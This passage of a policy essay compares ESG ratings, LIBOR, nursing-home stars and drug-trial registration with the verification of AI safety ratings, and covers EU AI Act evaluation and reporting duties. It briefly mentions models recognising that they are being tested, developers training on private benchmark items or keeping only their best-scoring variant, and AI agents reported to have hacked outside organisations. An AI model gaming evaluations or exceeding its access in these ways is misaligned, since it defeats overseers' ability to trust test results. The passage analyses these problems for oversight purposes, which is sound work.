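Disclosure is also harder for AI ratings, because a developer that sees a benchmark's private requests can train its model on them, whereas a company can't use its own emissions figures to cheat on its next rating. The European Union exempts trade secrets from disclosure, and a benchmark owner would probably rely on a similar exemption. The developer, unable to see the requests, would then have to accept its scores or let a third party check them.

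### Freedom of method

Article 28 of the regulation forbids ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities to interfere with the content of ratings or with methodologies, and the law on credit ratings has a similar rule. Raters determine their own methods (recital 32), on the grounds that a variety of methods serves different users and promotes competition (recital 36). The Commission had discarded the option of minimum requirements for the content of ratings at an early stage.

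Article 15 nevertheless requires methods to be rigorous, systematic, independent and capable of justification. Chiu (2024), in *Regulating ESG Rating and Data Product Providers*, doubts that a supervisor can enforce these requirements. EU rules can define rigour for a credit rating by one quantity, the probability that the borrower defaults. But there is no agreed way for an environmental score to treat a company that emits little carbon and wastes a lot of water.

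ESMA's record with credit rating agencies supports this doubt. Chiu finds that many of its enforcement cases concern internal controls and conflicts of interest. For example, ESMA fined Moody's over conflicts connected with a shareholder and S&P for releasing ratings too early. A supervisor can prove that a firm skipped a procedure much more easily than that its method lacked rigour. Chiu would replace the vague standards with a duty on raters to explain briefly, before a customer signs a contract, what is distinctive about their method.

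The same would probably happen with AI safety ratings. A supervisor could prove that a rater had failed to disclose a payment, but would struggle to prove that one attempt per request was not "rigorous" enough.

### Why the data stayed outside

Recital 25 explains why the regulation leaves out data products. It acknowledges that banks, insurers and investment firms use them alongside ratings, but says these institutions should themselves answer for any accusation of *greenwashing*, meaning exaggerated environmental claims, about the products they sell. On this reasoning, the regulation should not cover firms that only distribute ESG information, such as emissions datasets or records of controversies.

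This is a weak reason for treating data and ratings differently, because a fund manager who relies on a bad rating is just as responsible for the fund as one who relies on bad data. A better argument would be that buyers can check data more easily, because they can compare an emissions figure with the company's own report. But they can't do this for the estimates that raters and data sellers use when a company hasn't reported anything.

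The Commission must evaluate the regulation by 2 January 2029. Under Article 52, it must assess whether providers of data products should come within the scope, and whether the regulation, including the non-interference rule, has improved the quality of ratings. The Commission can propose amendments with its report.

According to Chiu, ESG indices also largely escape regulation. Some investment funds automatically buy whatever shares an ESG index contains, so the index provider's judgements determine what the funds buy without a fund manager reviewing them. These indices fall under an older EU law on financial benchmarks, which regulates most stock market indices lightly. Chiu's account is that raters selling to professional fund managers face stricter rules than index providers, although fund managers are better able to question what they buy.

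### Voluntary codes with a wider scope

The EU could have followed a broader model. In November 2021 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of financial market regulators, issued recommendations for providers of both ESG ratings and ESG data products. According to the European Commission, Japan became the first country to introduce a draft code of conduct in July 2022, and that code also covered both.

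The United Kingdom initially took the same approach. In 2022 its financial regulator, the FCA, saw a clear rationale for overseeing certain data and rating providers. Global ELR's *FCA identifies clear rationale for regulating ESG data and ratings providers* (2022) reports that 39 of the 44 respondents to the FCA's consultation supported either a voluntary code or formal regulation, and most of the 39 preferred regulation. A voluntary industry code followed, covering data products as well as ratings.

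But the binding British rules cover only ratings. A&O Shearman's *ESG ratings providers* traces them from a Treasury consultation in March 2023 to final legislation in December 2025. The EU and the UK both drew on international recommendations that included data products, but left those products out of their laws. A voluntary code can easily include data sellers, because a firm that finds it burdensome can ignore it. A licensing law has to define exactly who needs a licence, and "anyone who sells ESG data" could cover a very large number of firms.

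The FCA published its final rules on 3 November 2026. Its *ESG ratings* says raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028, unless an exclusion applies. As in the EU, the regime does not prescribe a methodology or a particular view of sustainability.

The British test is based on what a product does, and it covers ratings likely to influence certain investment decisions. Legal 500's *FCA Publishes Final Rules For Regulation Of ESG Rating Providers* (2026) points out that this can include a product marketed as ESG data if it has an established methodology and a defined ranking system. Raters will need controls over both the ratings and the underlying data. Rated companies can ask for the data and correct errors, with at least two business days to do so before the first publication.

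The boundary between ratings and data is thin. The Global Regulatory Developments Journal (2025) reports that the government wanted an earlier draft of the British law to cover narrow products such as "controversy scores", which rate companies on the scandals they have been involved in. A dataset that only lists the same scandals would have no ranking system.

According to Mondaq's *ESG ratings new regulated activity*, the UK excludes ratings that arise from charitable, academic or journalistic activity if the rater either gets no payment or other financial advantage or rates only occasionally. Payment therefore matters more than under the EU's exclusion for non-profits. A European non-profit loses that exclusion if it charges companies to get rated, but the EU text doesn't mention other income from them, such as consulting fees. Such fees might make the rating commercial, but a rule that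 explicitly covered money from rated parties would be clearer.

### Where the raters disagree

ESG raters often disagree about the same company, much more than credit rating agencies do. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), the best-known study of this disagreement, compared six raters. It is usually cited for an average correlation of about 0.54 between raters' scores, where 1 would mean the scores rise and fall exactly together. At 0.54, one rater's scores account for only about 29% of the variation in another's.

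The study divides the disagreement into three parts, usually cited as follows:

| Source of disagreement | What differs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How raters assess the same attribute | About 56% |
| Scope | Which attributes they include | About 38% |
| Weights | How much each attribute counts | About 6% |

An invented example shows why measurement can matter much more than weights. Two raters score a company out of 100 on emissions and labour practices, and both give it 70 for emissions. Rater A judges labour practices by staff turnover and gives 40, while rater B counts lawsuits by employees and gives 80. Rater A weights the two scores equally, for a total of 55. Rater B gives emissions 60% of the weight, for a total of 74.

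The raters are 19 points apart. If a regulator made B adopt A's weights, B's total would rise to 75 and the gap would grow to 20. If B instead kept its own weights but adopted A's labour score, its total would fall to 58 and the gap would shrink to 3. A reader who saw only the totals and weights would learn very little about why the raters disagree.

The study's figures count against a rule that applies only to the published score and its weights, since it would cover about 6% of the disagreement and leave the underlying measurements unchanged. The EU's disclosures go further, since subscribers also learn which indicators and data sources a rater uses. Glavas expects that investors will finally be able to see whether two raters disagree because they used different data or weighted the same data differently. In the example, a subscriber to both would learn that one uses turnover and the other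 lawsuits. But the subscriber wouldn't necessarily get the turnover figure itself, and so might not notice if it was wrong.

However, the 56% includes differences in method, such as the choice between turnover and lawsuits, where both figures may be accurate. A rule on data quality would help where a figure is wrong, outdated or poorly estimated, but it would not resolve the rest of the disagreement.

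Tests of AI refusal also often rank models differently, and a rule about how to average the results would not resolve those differences.

### Is the disagreement a problem?

Kumar, Hiremath and colleagues think the new ESG rules rest on a misunderstanding of what the ratings are for. They argue that raters measure different things for different investors, so disagreement isn't evidence of incompetence, and that no single outcome could show which rater was right, as default can for credit ratings. They add that large investors treat a rating as one input among many, and that a bad ESG rating can't spread losses through the financial system as inflated credit ratings did in 2008.

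This resembles Edmans's defence of diversity among ESG ratings, and Chiu partly agrees. She adopts a distinction between "good" and "bad" variance. Good variance comes from deliberate choices that offer investors different perspectives. Raters should explain these choices clearly, but a regulator shouldn't standardise them.

The distinction is helpful, but someone has to tell the two apart, which can't be done from the total scores. A 40-point difference on labour practices might arise because one rater chose to measure lawsuits rather than staff turnover, or because someone mistyped the turnover figure. The argument for diversity therefore supports leaving methods alone, but the data still needs checking.

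Kumar and colleagues would have regulators put more effort into the data at their source, by improving companies' own sustainability reports so that raters and investors start from comparable, audited figures. The EU has partly done this through a separate law that requires large companies to report on sustainability, which the European Commission expected to make ESG data more accurate and consistent. The EU therefore regulates the companies that report the data and the raters that grade those companies, but neither set of rules covers the firms in between, which collect, clean and estimate data for sale.

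The equivalent for AI would be to require developers to report test results in a standard form. This would help more with benchmarks that companies run internally than with those that outsiders run themselves. It would also depend on developers' honesty, unless someone audited the reports.

Kumar and colleagues also warn about licensing. They report that India's strict regime led several established global raters to leave rather than compromise their methodological independence, which gave investors fewer perspectives. They give no figures, and other countries' rules may be less demanding. Still, AI has few independent evaluators, so losing even two or three would matter more than it would in a market with 59 raters.

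In FCA research, 55% of ESG ratings users had concerns about how raters build the ratings, and 48% had concerns about transparency. These findings support the disclosure rules, which Kumar and colleagues mostly accept, more than they support rules on who may issue a rating.

### A scoreboard and a floor

Glavas accepts that raters should choose their own methods, but doubts that disclosure and competition will maintain standards, because competition can lead even honest raters to lower theirs. He proposes two additions.

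The first is a public *scoreboard*, modelled on CEREP, the EU's repository of credit rating histories. ESMA would publish each ESG rater's past ratings, how often it revises them, how old its data are and what share of each score is based on estimates. ESG ratings can't be checked against defaults, so ESMA would judge each product against the objective its rater must declare. Glavas thinks ESMA could do this without reopening the regulation, perhaps with some extra reporting rules. Raters' disclosures will start going into a central EU database in January 2028.

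Most of these statistics would show how carefully a rater works, and only indirectly whether its ratings are right. A rater that rarely revises its ratings may have been correct from the start, or may have stopped paying attention. Declared objectives help if they concern something observable. Investors could eventually compare a rating of flood risk with flood losses, but it is harder to say what would prove a rating of a company's "social impact" wrong.

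An AI scoreboard could list old grades and corrections, the model version the rater tested, and the share of answers that only an automatic scorer marked. None of this would require a regulator to decide which model is safe.

The second proposal, a *floor* or minimum standard for the data, would limit how much of a score may rest on estimates and how old the data may be. Raters would still choose the weights. Glavas acknowledges that a binding rule on inputs is in tension with the non-interference rule and probably needs a change in the law. He sees the Commission's 2029 review as the natural time to make that change.

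Companies that report little would be the most likely to lose their ratings under a floor on reported data, and some would welcome that. Suppose a rating uses ten equally weighted indicators, six of them estimated, and the law allows at most 40% of a score to come from estimates. The rater must find reported figures for two of the estimated indicators or withdraw the rating. In AI, four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index didn't answer its survey. A floor that required their answers would have left them without a grade, so an AI version would need to let a rater publish a low grade for missing evidence.

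### Five AI publications under the EU definition

Nobody has applied the EU definition to AI safety, so the author interprets it here by analogy, replacing "environmental, social or governance factors" with "AI safety" and "investment decisions" with decisions to buy, use or invest in AI.

| Publication | Does it meet the definition? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A free index from a non-profit | Yes, if it has a set method | Outside, under point (q) |
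| A paid index | Yes | Inside |
| A raw benchmark score | No, because it has no rating categories | Outside, under point (e) |
| A safety certificate | Probably, since pass or fail can be a ranking system | Depends on whom it targets |
| A developer's own risk level | No, because it is self-disclosure (recital 20) | Outside |

The regulation already covers ratings of a single governance factor, or even part of one. It may therefore apply directly, rather than by analogy, to a firm that sells European investors a grade for how well AI companies are governed. A grade for a model is different, because a model is neither a company nor a financial product.

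Of the five, only the paid index is clearly covered. The free indices from the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI would not be covered as long as their purposes were non-commercial and they didn't charge for ratings or access. METR's time horizons and the scores on ARC-AGI-3 would count as data. MLCommons' grades, which run from Poor to Excellent, would count as ratings, so coverage would depend on whether MLCommons charged developers for testing.

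Certificates are the hardest case. The EU excludes them only if they do not target investment or financial decisions. Many energy or safety certificates for buildings would be excluded on that basis, but an AI safety certificate would probably be used mainly to persuade customers. An AI ratings law would cover such a certificate if it treated purchases like investments, but if it copied the EU text word for word, it would cover the certificate only if it also targeted investors.

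The definition could also let raters avoid regulation by keeping their methods loose. Under the regulation, a rating needs an established methodology, which should be rule-based where analysts make the judgement. The Future of Life Institute lets each expert decide how heavily to weigh its indicators. A commercial rater that did the same might argue that it has no rule-based method and therefore issues no ratings, whereas SaferAI's method, with its 65 weighted criteria, would clearly be rule-based. A law for AI would work better if it covered any grade that a rater sells, however loose the method.

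### What the EU rules would do to the constructed rating

If the rater that gave the model an A sold its ratings to subscribers, it would need authorisation. It would have to disclose that developers pay it, so readers would at least know about the conflict of interest, and to state the limits of its method. A careful subscriber could then learn that the rater makes each request only once and tests only chat. The subscriber might suspect weak elicitation and poor construct validity, but wouldn't know how much either matters.

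The broken requests and the scorer's mistakes would be in the records the rater must keep. A supervisor could find them only by reading the answers. It could then object that the data were not of sufficient quality, but it couldn't order the rater to change the A to a B. The other four variants would remain hidden because the developer tested them itself. Nothing the rules require would show whether the model had recognised the test.

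A data floor in Glavas's sense would make the two errors in the logs much easier to find. If it required someone to reread 100 of the 960 answers the scorer had passed, that person would on average find about ten garbled requests and four unsafe answers. The rater would then have good reason to check the rest, and no official would have had to choose the rater's method.

But the rater could also avoid these requirements by selling the 96% figure without the A, because it would then be distributing data. Its subscribers would read the number much as they had read the grade, but the rater would no longer need authorisation or have to disclose who paid it or keep the records.

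## Rules for the data behind a number: interest rates, nursing homes and drug trials

Unlike the EU's ESG law, the rules for interest-rate benchmarks, American nursing homes and drug trials cover the data behind a published number. In each sector, people with an interest in the result had supplied or selected that data, and a rule covering only the published number would not have stopped them.

### How one bank could move LIBOR

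The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a set of daily interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other without collateral. Payments on many loans and derivatives depended on it. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the report of an inquiry led by the financial regulator Martin Wheatley, put the value of these contracts at $300 trillion or more.

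For each currency and length of loan, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 am. Thomson Reuters discarded the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest. A bank could answer without having borrowed anything that day.

Discarding the extremes limits the effect of a false answer but doesn't remove it. In this invented example, eight banks answer, and the two lowest and two highest answers don't count:

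| | Two lowest | Averaged | Two highest | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks honest | 3.00, 3.02 | 3.04, 3.06, 3.08, 3.10 | 3.12, 3.14 | 3.07% |
| One bank says 2.90 instead of 3.12 | 2.90, 3.00 | 3.02, 3.04, 3.06, 3.08 | 3.10, 3.14 | 3.05% |

The false 2.90 doesn't count either, but it pushes 3.02 into the average and 3.10 out of it, which lowers the rate by 0.02 percentage points to 3.05%. If the bank pays LIBOR on $100 billion of contracts, that drop saves it $5 million in three months. A lower false answer would save it no more, since an answer of 1% also produces 3.05%. But if the bank at 3.14 also says 2.90, the rate falls to 3.03%.

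Banks had two reasons to lie. Their traders held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR, and a high answer could make a bank look as if it had trouble borrowing. Barclays gave false answers for both reasons, and in June 2012 the British regulator fined it £59.5 million and US authorities fined it $360 million. HM Treasury notes that Barclays had no specific controls on its answers until December 2009, and that its compliance department failed to deal with the problem on three occasions when staff raised it.

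Outsiders would have struggled to catch a false answer because banks had no duty to record the trades behind their answers, and nobody had a standard procedure for checking them. Thomson Reuters could apply the published formula correctly and still publish a manipulated rate.

### What regulators did about the inputs

Wheatley recommended that submitting answers and running the benchmark become regulated activities, with criminal penalties for manipulation. Banks would base their answers on their own transactions where possible, then on other banks' transactions, then on quotes, and on expert judgement only as a last resort. They would keep records of the transactions and pay outside auditors to check their procedures. Wheatley also wanted to cut the number of published rates from 150 to 20, because many had too few trades to support them. HM Treasury said the government accepted his recommendations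 in full.

Data that is useful to a regulator can do harm when it is published. The benchmark's owner had published every bank's answer daily so that the public could hold banks to account. But this also helped a bank estimate how far its next answer would move the rate, and gave it a reason to hide any difficulty in borrowing. Wheatley proposed delaying publication by at least three months, while the administrator and the regulator kept immediate access.

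IOSCO (2013), the global regulators' body, then issued 19 principles for financial benchmarks of all kinds. The central one requires a benchmark to be based on an active market with real transactions between independent parties. On a day with little trading, an administrator may still use firm offers to buy or sell, or extrapolate from earlier trades, but must briefly explain how much judgement it used. Administrators should also keep records for five years and give them to regulators promptly on request.

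The European Union made similar duties binding in its 2016 Benchmarks Regulation. Article 11 requires input data to be verifiable, and to be transaction data if that is available and appropriate. Administrators must keep all input data for at least five years, including any data they disregarded and their reasons, in a form that lets somebody replicate the benchmark. An equivalent rule for AI would require raters to keep the evaluation runs they discard.

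The regulation applies directly to the banks and other supervised firms that contribute data, as well as to benchmark administrators. Contributors must record the information behind each submission and their own financial exposure to the benchmark, so an investigator can see what a bank stood to gain on the day it made an unusual submission.

Regulators have more power over benchmarks than over credit or ESG ratings. If a critical benchmark is at risk of no longer representing its market, regulators can order its administrator to change the methodology. The non-interference rules would forbid such an order for a rating. The difference makes some sense, because a rating contains more opinion than a benchmark, which is supposed to match an observable market.

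Since 1 January 2026, most of these duties have applied to far fewer benchmarks, under the amending law described in Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Regulation (EU) 2025/914 amending the BMR* (2025). The old rules put a disproportionate burden on administrators of small benchmarks, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/914 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The law now mainly covers critical and significant benchmarks, two kinds of climate benchmark and certain commodity benchmarks. A benchmark normally becomes significant once financial products worth €50 billion use it, though national authorities can designate smaller ones and administrators can ask to opt in. The Danish interest rate CIBOR remains covered because it passed the threshold, as FX News Group's *Danish regulator receives notification of CIBOR as significant benchmark*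 reports.

A similar threshold for AI ratings would be harder to apply, because a regulator can add up the contracts that refer to CIBOR, but nobody records which purchases depended on a safety grade.

### Why better policing didn't save LIBOR

In *The future of LIBOR*, a speech he gave as head of the FCA, Bailey (2017) said that controls had improved greatly since the FCA took over supervision in 2013 and that he had no evidence of new wrongdoing. But banks had largely stopped doing the kind of borrowing from each other that LIBOR was meant to measure. For one combination of currency and loan length, about a dozen banks had made only fifteen transactions of potentially qualifying size in all of 2016, even though the rate was published every business day.

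Even honest banks therefore still relied on judgement. If the market barely exists, Bailey asked, "how can even the best run benchmark measure it?" The banks were also uneasy about giving answers they couldn't check, and the FCA had spent years persuading them not to leave. EU law let authorities compel a bank to contribute for up to 24 months, but not to make the trades needed to support its answers.

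Bailey asked the banks to keep LIBOR going voluntarily until the end of 2021, to give users time to move to other rates. Britain had chosen a reformed version of SONIA, an overnight rate. According to Baker McKenzie, an official committee in the United States picked SOFR, a rate for overnight loans secured by government bonds, in June 2017. Central banks collect data on the transactions behind both rates from all relevant market participants, so no panel has to give an opinion. Most LIBOR rates ended after 2021, and banks stopped submitting answers for the main dollar rates in June 2023.

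The replacements are easier to verify, but they don't measure quite the same thing. LIBOR covered loans of up to a year and rose when lenders worried about banks. SOFR is largely unaffected by such worries. Bailey argued that many users had never needed a rate that reflected them, which is probably right for someone hedging against changes in general interest rates. But a bank that wants its loan income to rise with its own borrowing costs is worse off with SOFR. AI evaluators face a similar choice, because counting refusals in a chat test is much easier than observing how an agent behaves over months of real work.

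### Nursing-home stars and the payroll

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began rating nursing homes from one to five stars in December 2008. It bases the ratings on health inspections, staffing and measures of residents' health. Government inspectors produced the inspection results, but the homes supplied the staffing figures and most of the health measures.

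To calculate a home's overall rating, CMS started with its inspection stars. It added one star if staffing earned four or five stars and beat the inspection rating, and another if the health measures earned five. A home with three stars from inspectors could therefore gain two more from figures it had largely supplied itself. Katie Thomas of *The New York Times* described this weakness in *Medicare Star Ratings Allow Nursing Homes to Game the System* (2014).

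Nursing homes reported their staffing on a form covering the two weeks before their annual inspection, and nobody routinely checked the form against payroll. A home that expected inspectors could also bring in extra nurses temporarily, so even an accurate form might be misleading about the rest of the year.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the government to collect nursing homes' staffing data from payroll and other records that it could verify and audit. CMS made submission compulsory in July 2016 and started using the data in its star ratings in April 2018. Homes now report each worker's paid hours for every day, including those of agency staff. If a home doesn't submit the data, or an audit finds significant discrepancies, CMS can cut its staffing rating to one star.

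Jordan Rau's *It's Almost Like a Ghost Town* (Kaiser Health News, 2018) analysed the first results for more than 14,000 homes, and found that seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method. The average decrease was 12%. False reporting does not explain all of the drop, because the old form covered an unusual two weeks and the payroll data leave out unpaid overtime. In July 2018, CMS gave nearly 1,400 homes one star for staffing because they had too many days without a registered nurse, or because their data were missing or could not be verified.

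Daily records also showed day-to-day changes in staffing that a two-week total could not. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, studied a year of payroll data from 15,399 homes. Staffing dropped sharply at weekends, and rose around inspections before falling again. More than half of the homes met the level CMS expected for their residents on fewer than one day in five. In 2022 CMS added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the star ratings, measures that would have been very hard to calculate from the old form.

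These studies show that the staffing figures became more accurate. They don't show that residents received more care because of it.

Payroll data are hard to fake because a nursing home also uses them to pay its workers, who would notice missing wages, and to report those wages to the tax authorities. An AI test has fewer such records. The closest may be the log of requests that a developer keeps for billing when an outside evaluator uses its model. If the evaluator reports 1,000 requests but the developer charged for 5,000, somebody should ask what the other 4,000 were for. This check wouldn't work for a test the developer runs itself, because the developer would hold every record.

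Most of the health measures still come from assessments by the homes' own staff. *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) compared these with Medicare's hospital bills and found that homes had reported only 57.5% of the falls that put a resident in hospital with a major injury. A home that leaves out such falls looks safer than one that reports them all. The assessments also affect the staffing stars, because CMS uses them to adjust staffing hours for how much care residents need.

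In 2023 CMS began auditing some of these entries, checking whether homes had wrongly recorded residents as having schizophrenia, a diagnosis that excludes them from a measure of antipsychotic drug use. The audits cover only that diagnosis, and the payroll reform fixed only one self-reported input, so much of the rest still depends on what the homes report.

### Drug trials that nobody heard about

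A drug company can mislead doctors with accurate data by publishing only its successful trials. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) measured the effect of this selective publication in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They compared journal articles with reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had received the results of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants.

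| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, and 94% of them would have looked positive. The FDA considered 51% of all 74 trials positive. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. The FDA had the evidence all along, so giving data to a regulator had not kept doctors from being misled.

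Registration addresses this by listing trials publicly before anyone knows their results. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for most drug trials after the earliest phase, but allows it up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. The entry must name the main outcome, such as deaths within a year. If the company later publishes an article with blood pressure as the main outcome instead, readers can see the change.

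Large heart-disease trials give some evidence that declaring outcomes in advance matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance. Medicine changed in other ways over the same period, so this requirement may explain only part of the fall. But the fall is what one would expect if researchers had previously been choosing their best-looking outcome after seeing the results.

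Somebody still has to compare the published articles with the trial register. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals. They found misreported outcomes in 58 and sent a correction letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters.

### Results that arrive late or never

The US law also requires sponsors to post summary results on the website ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The statutory fine is up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covered 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of these trials, including 40.9% that met the deadline.

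Europe had a similar problem. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found results for 49.5% of 7,274 trials. Commercial sponsors had reported 68.1% of theirs and non-commercial sponsors, many of them universities, only 11.0%. Drug companies have more reason to hide results than universities do, but they also have staff to handle the reporting. Academics who evaluate AI would probably have the same difficulty meeting reporting duties.

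Weak enforcement contributed to the missing results. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after the law passed, and until then it had fined nobody under these rules. The register was still useful because it let researchers count the overdue results and name the sponsors responsible. Unpublished trials had been harder to detect in the 1990s.

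Journals report failed antidepressant trials more accurately than they used to, but still not accurately enough. In 2022, Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison for four newer drugs and found that journals had accurately reported almost half of the negative or questionable trials, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs.

### Why the FDA wants each patient's data

The FDA asks companies for patient-level data when they apply to sell a drug, because even a complete summary can misdescribe what happened to patients. With the data, FDA statisticians can repeat the companies' analysis. FDA inspectors also visit trial sites and compare the data with medical records. The European Medicines Agency traditionally relied more on the companies' analyses, and began a pilot project on patient-level data in 2022.

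Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, shows what such data can reveal. A 2001 article reported that the drug was generally well tolerated and effective. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the underlying records and found no benefit over a placebo on the outcomes chosen in advance, and more suicidal behaviour than the article had reported. The original researchers had labelled some of these cases "emotional lability". This is a fault in scoring, much like an AI judge marking unsafe answers as safe, and nobody could have found it by checking the article's arithmetic.

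US law doesn't require companies to publish patient-level data, partly to protect patients' privacy. Outside researchers usually depend on a company's consent, a court case or a data-sharing scheme for access to it.

### Five tools and seven faults

Regulators in these sectors used five tools. *Source verification* compares a figure with the record it should come from, such as a payroll. *Retention* requires someone to keep that record. *Advance registration* lists the tests and their methods before there are any results. *Disclosure to a regulator* gives officials the data in confidence, while *publication* makes the data available to everyone. The table applies each tool to the rater that gave a model an A for scoring 96%.

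| Tool | What it would require | Faults it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Source verification | An independent person rereads a sample of requests and answers | Broken test items and faulty scoring |
| Retention | The rater keeps its requests, answers, scoring decisions and discarded runs | None alone, but later checks depend on it |
| Advance registration | The developer lists all five variants before testing them | Selective reporting |
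| Disclosure to a regulator | The rater and developer hand over all their logs and payment records | Broken items, faulty scoring, selective reporting and the conflict of interest, if officials examine them |
| Publication | Anyone can read the requests, answers and method | Broken items, faulty scoring and, in part, poor construct validity |

Source verification could take little work here, because a random sample of just 50 of the answers the scorer passed would have almost a 90% chance of including an unsafe one.

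No tool in the table measures weak elicitation, so a regulator would need a new test for it, much as the FCA needed transactions that banks had never made. A regulator could detect evaluation awareness only if the logs preserved some mention of the test.

Advance registration would also be easier to evade for AI tests than for drug trials. A drug trial takes months or years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients, so many people know about it. A developer can test five variants in an afternoon, choose the best and register only that one. A benchmark owner could prevent this by keeping its requests private and recording every run, but the developer could still practise on similar requests of its own.

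The rater never saw the four rejected variants, so a rule would have to require the developer to keep the results of all five tests and show them to the regulator on request. EU law places a similar duty on banks that contribute to a benchmark.

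## Access to AI evaluation data

A regulator that wants to check a safety rating needs the data behind it. AI laws in the European Union, California and New York all require developers to report on how they assess their most powerful models, but none expressly requires them to keep every test run, including the ones they discarded. These reporting duties apply only to the companies that build the models, so they don't require outside raters to keep or share their test records.

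### What developers must record in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under Article 53, reproduced by Better Regulation, the developer of such a model must keep up-to-date technical documentation that covers the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. The developer must give the documentation to national authorities or the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules) on request, but the public has no right to see it.

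The Act sets stricter rules for models with *systemic risk*, the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The second section of Annex XI applies only to these models, according to the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025). Under *Article 55*, the authorities must keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets.

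Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted in 2025. Signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office a *model report* when they release a model. The report gives the results of the relevant evaluations and explains how the developer ran them, scored them and elicited the model's abilities. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

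Five samples may not be enough. Suppose the developer in the constructed example had run the 1,000 harmful requests itself and put the 96% in a model report. Five random samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one of the 100 garbled requests, but less than a 20% chance of including any of the 40 unsafe answers that the scorer missed. With 50 samples, the chance of including at least one of those unsafe answers rises to 88%. The AI Office would therefore have to ask for more samples routinely, not only when something already looked wrong.

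Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators assess their models. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model that has already complied. The second exemption depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks, so a faulty benchmark score could excuse a developer from the outside evaluation that might have revealed the fault.

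### The Commission's requests and its own tests

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, it can request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The article doesn't mention logs, but this wording probably covers both logs and discarded runs, if the developer still has them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request, or answering it misleadingly, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

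The European Commission sent AI developers its first requests for information in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests without naming the recipients. According to Mondaq, one set concerned security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. A second set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative.

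In October, Virkkunen discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. None of these accounts mentions a demand for test logs, so it isn't clear how detailed the Commission's review has been.

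The Commission can test the model itself if the information it receives is insufficient. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also allows such tests to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state during a conversation. Its access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have, and the developer may not impose limits that would materially impede the evaluation. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing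 the German news site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for such tests.

Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's existing records, which may be incomplete. Testing a model under Article 92 produces new evaluation data under conditions the Commission controls, but it takes far more expertise and computing power.

### Summaries for the public in California and New York

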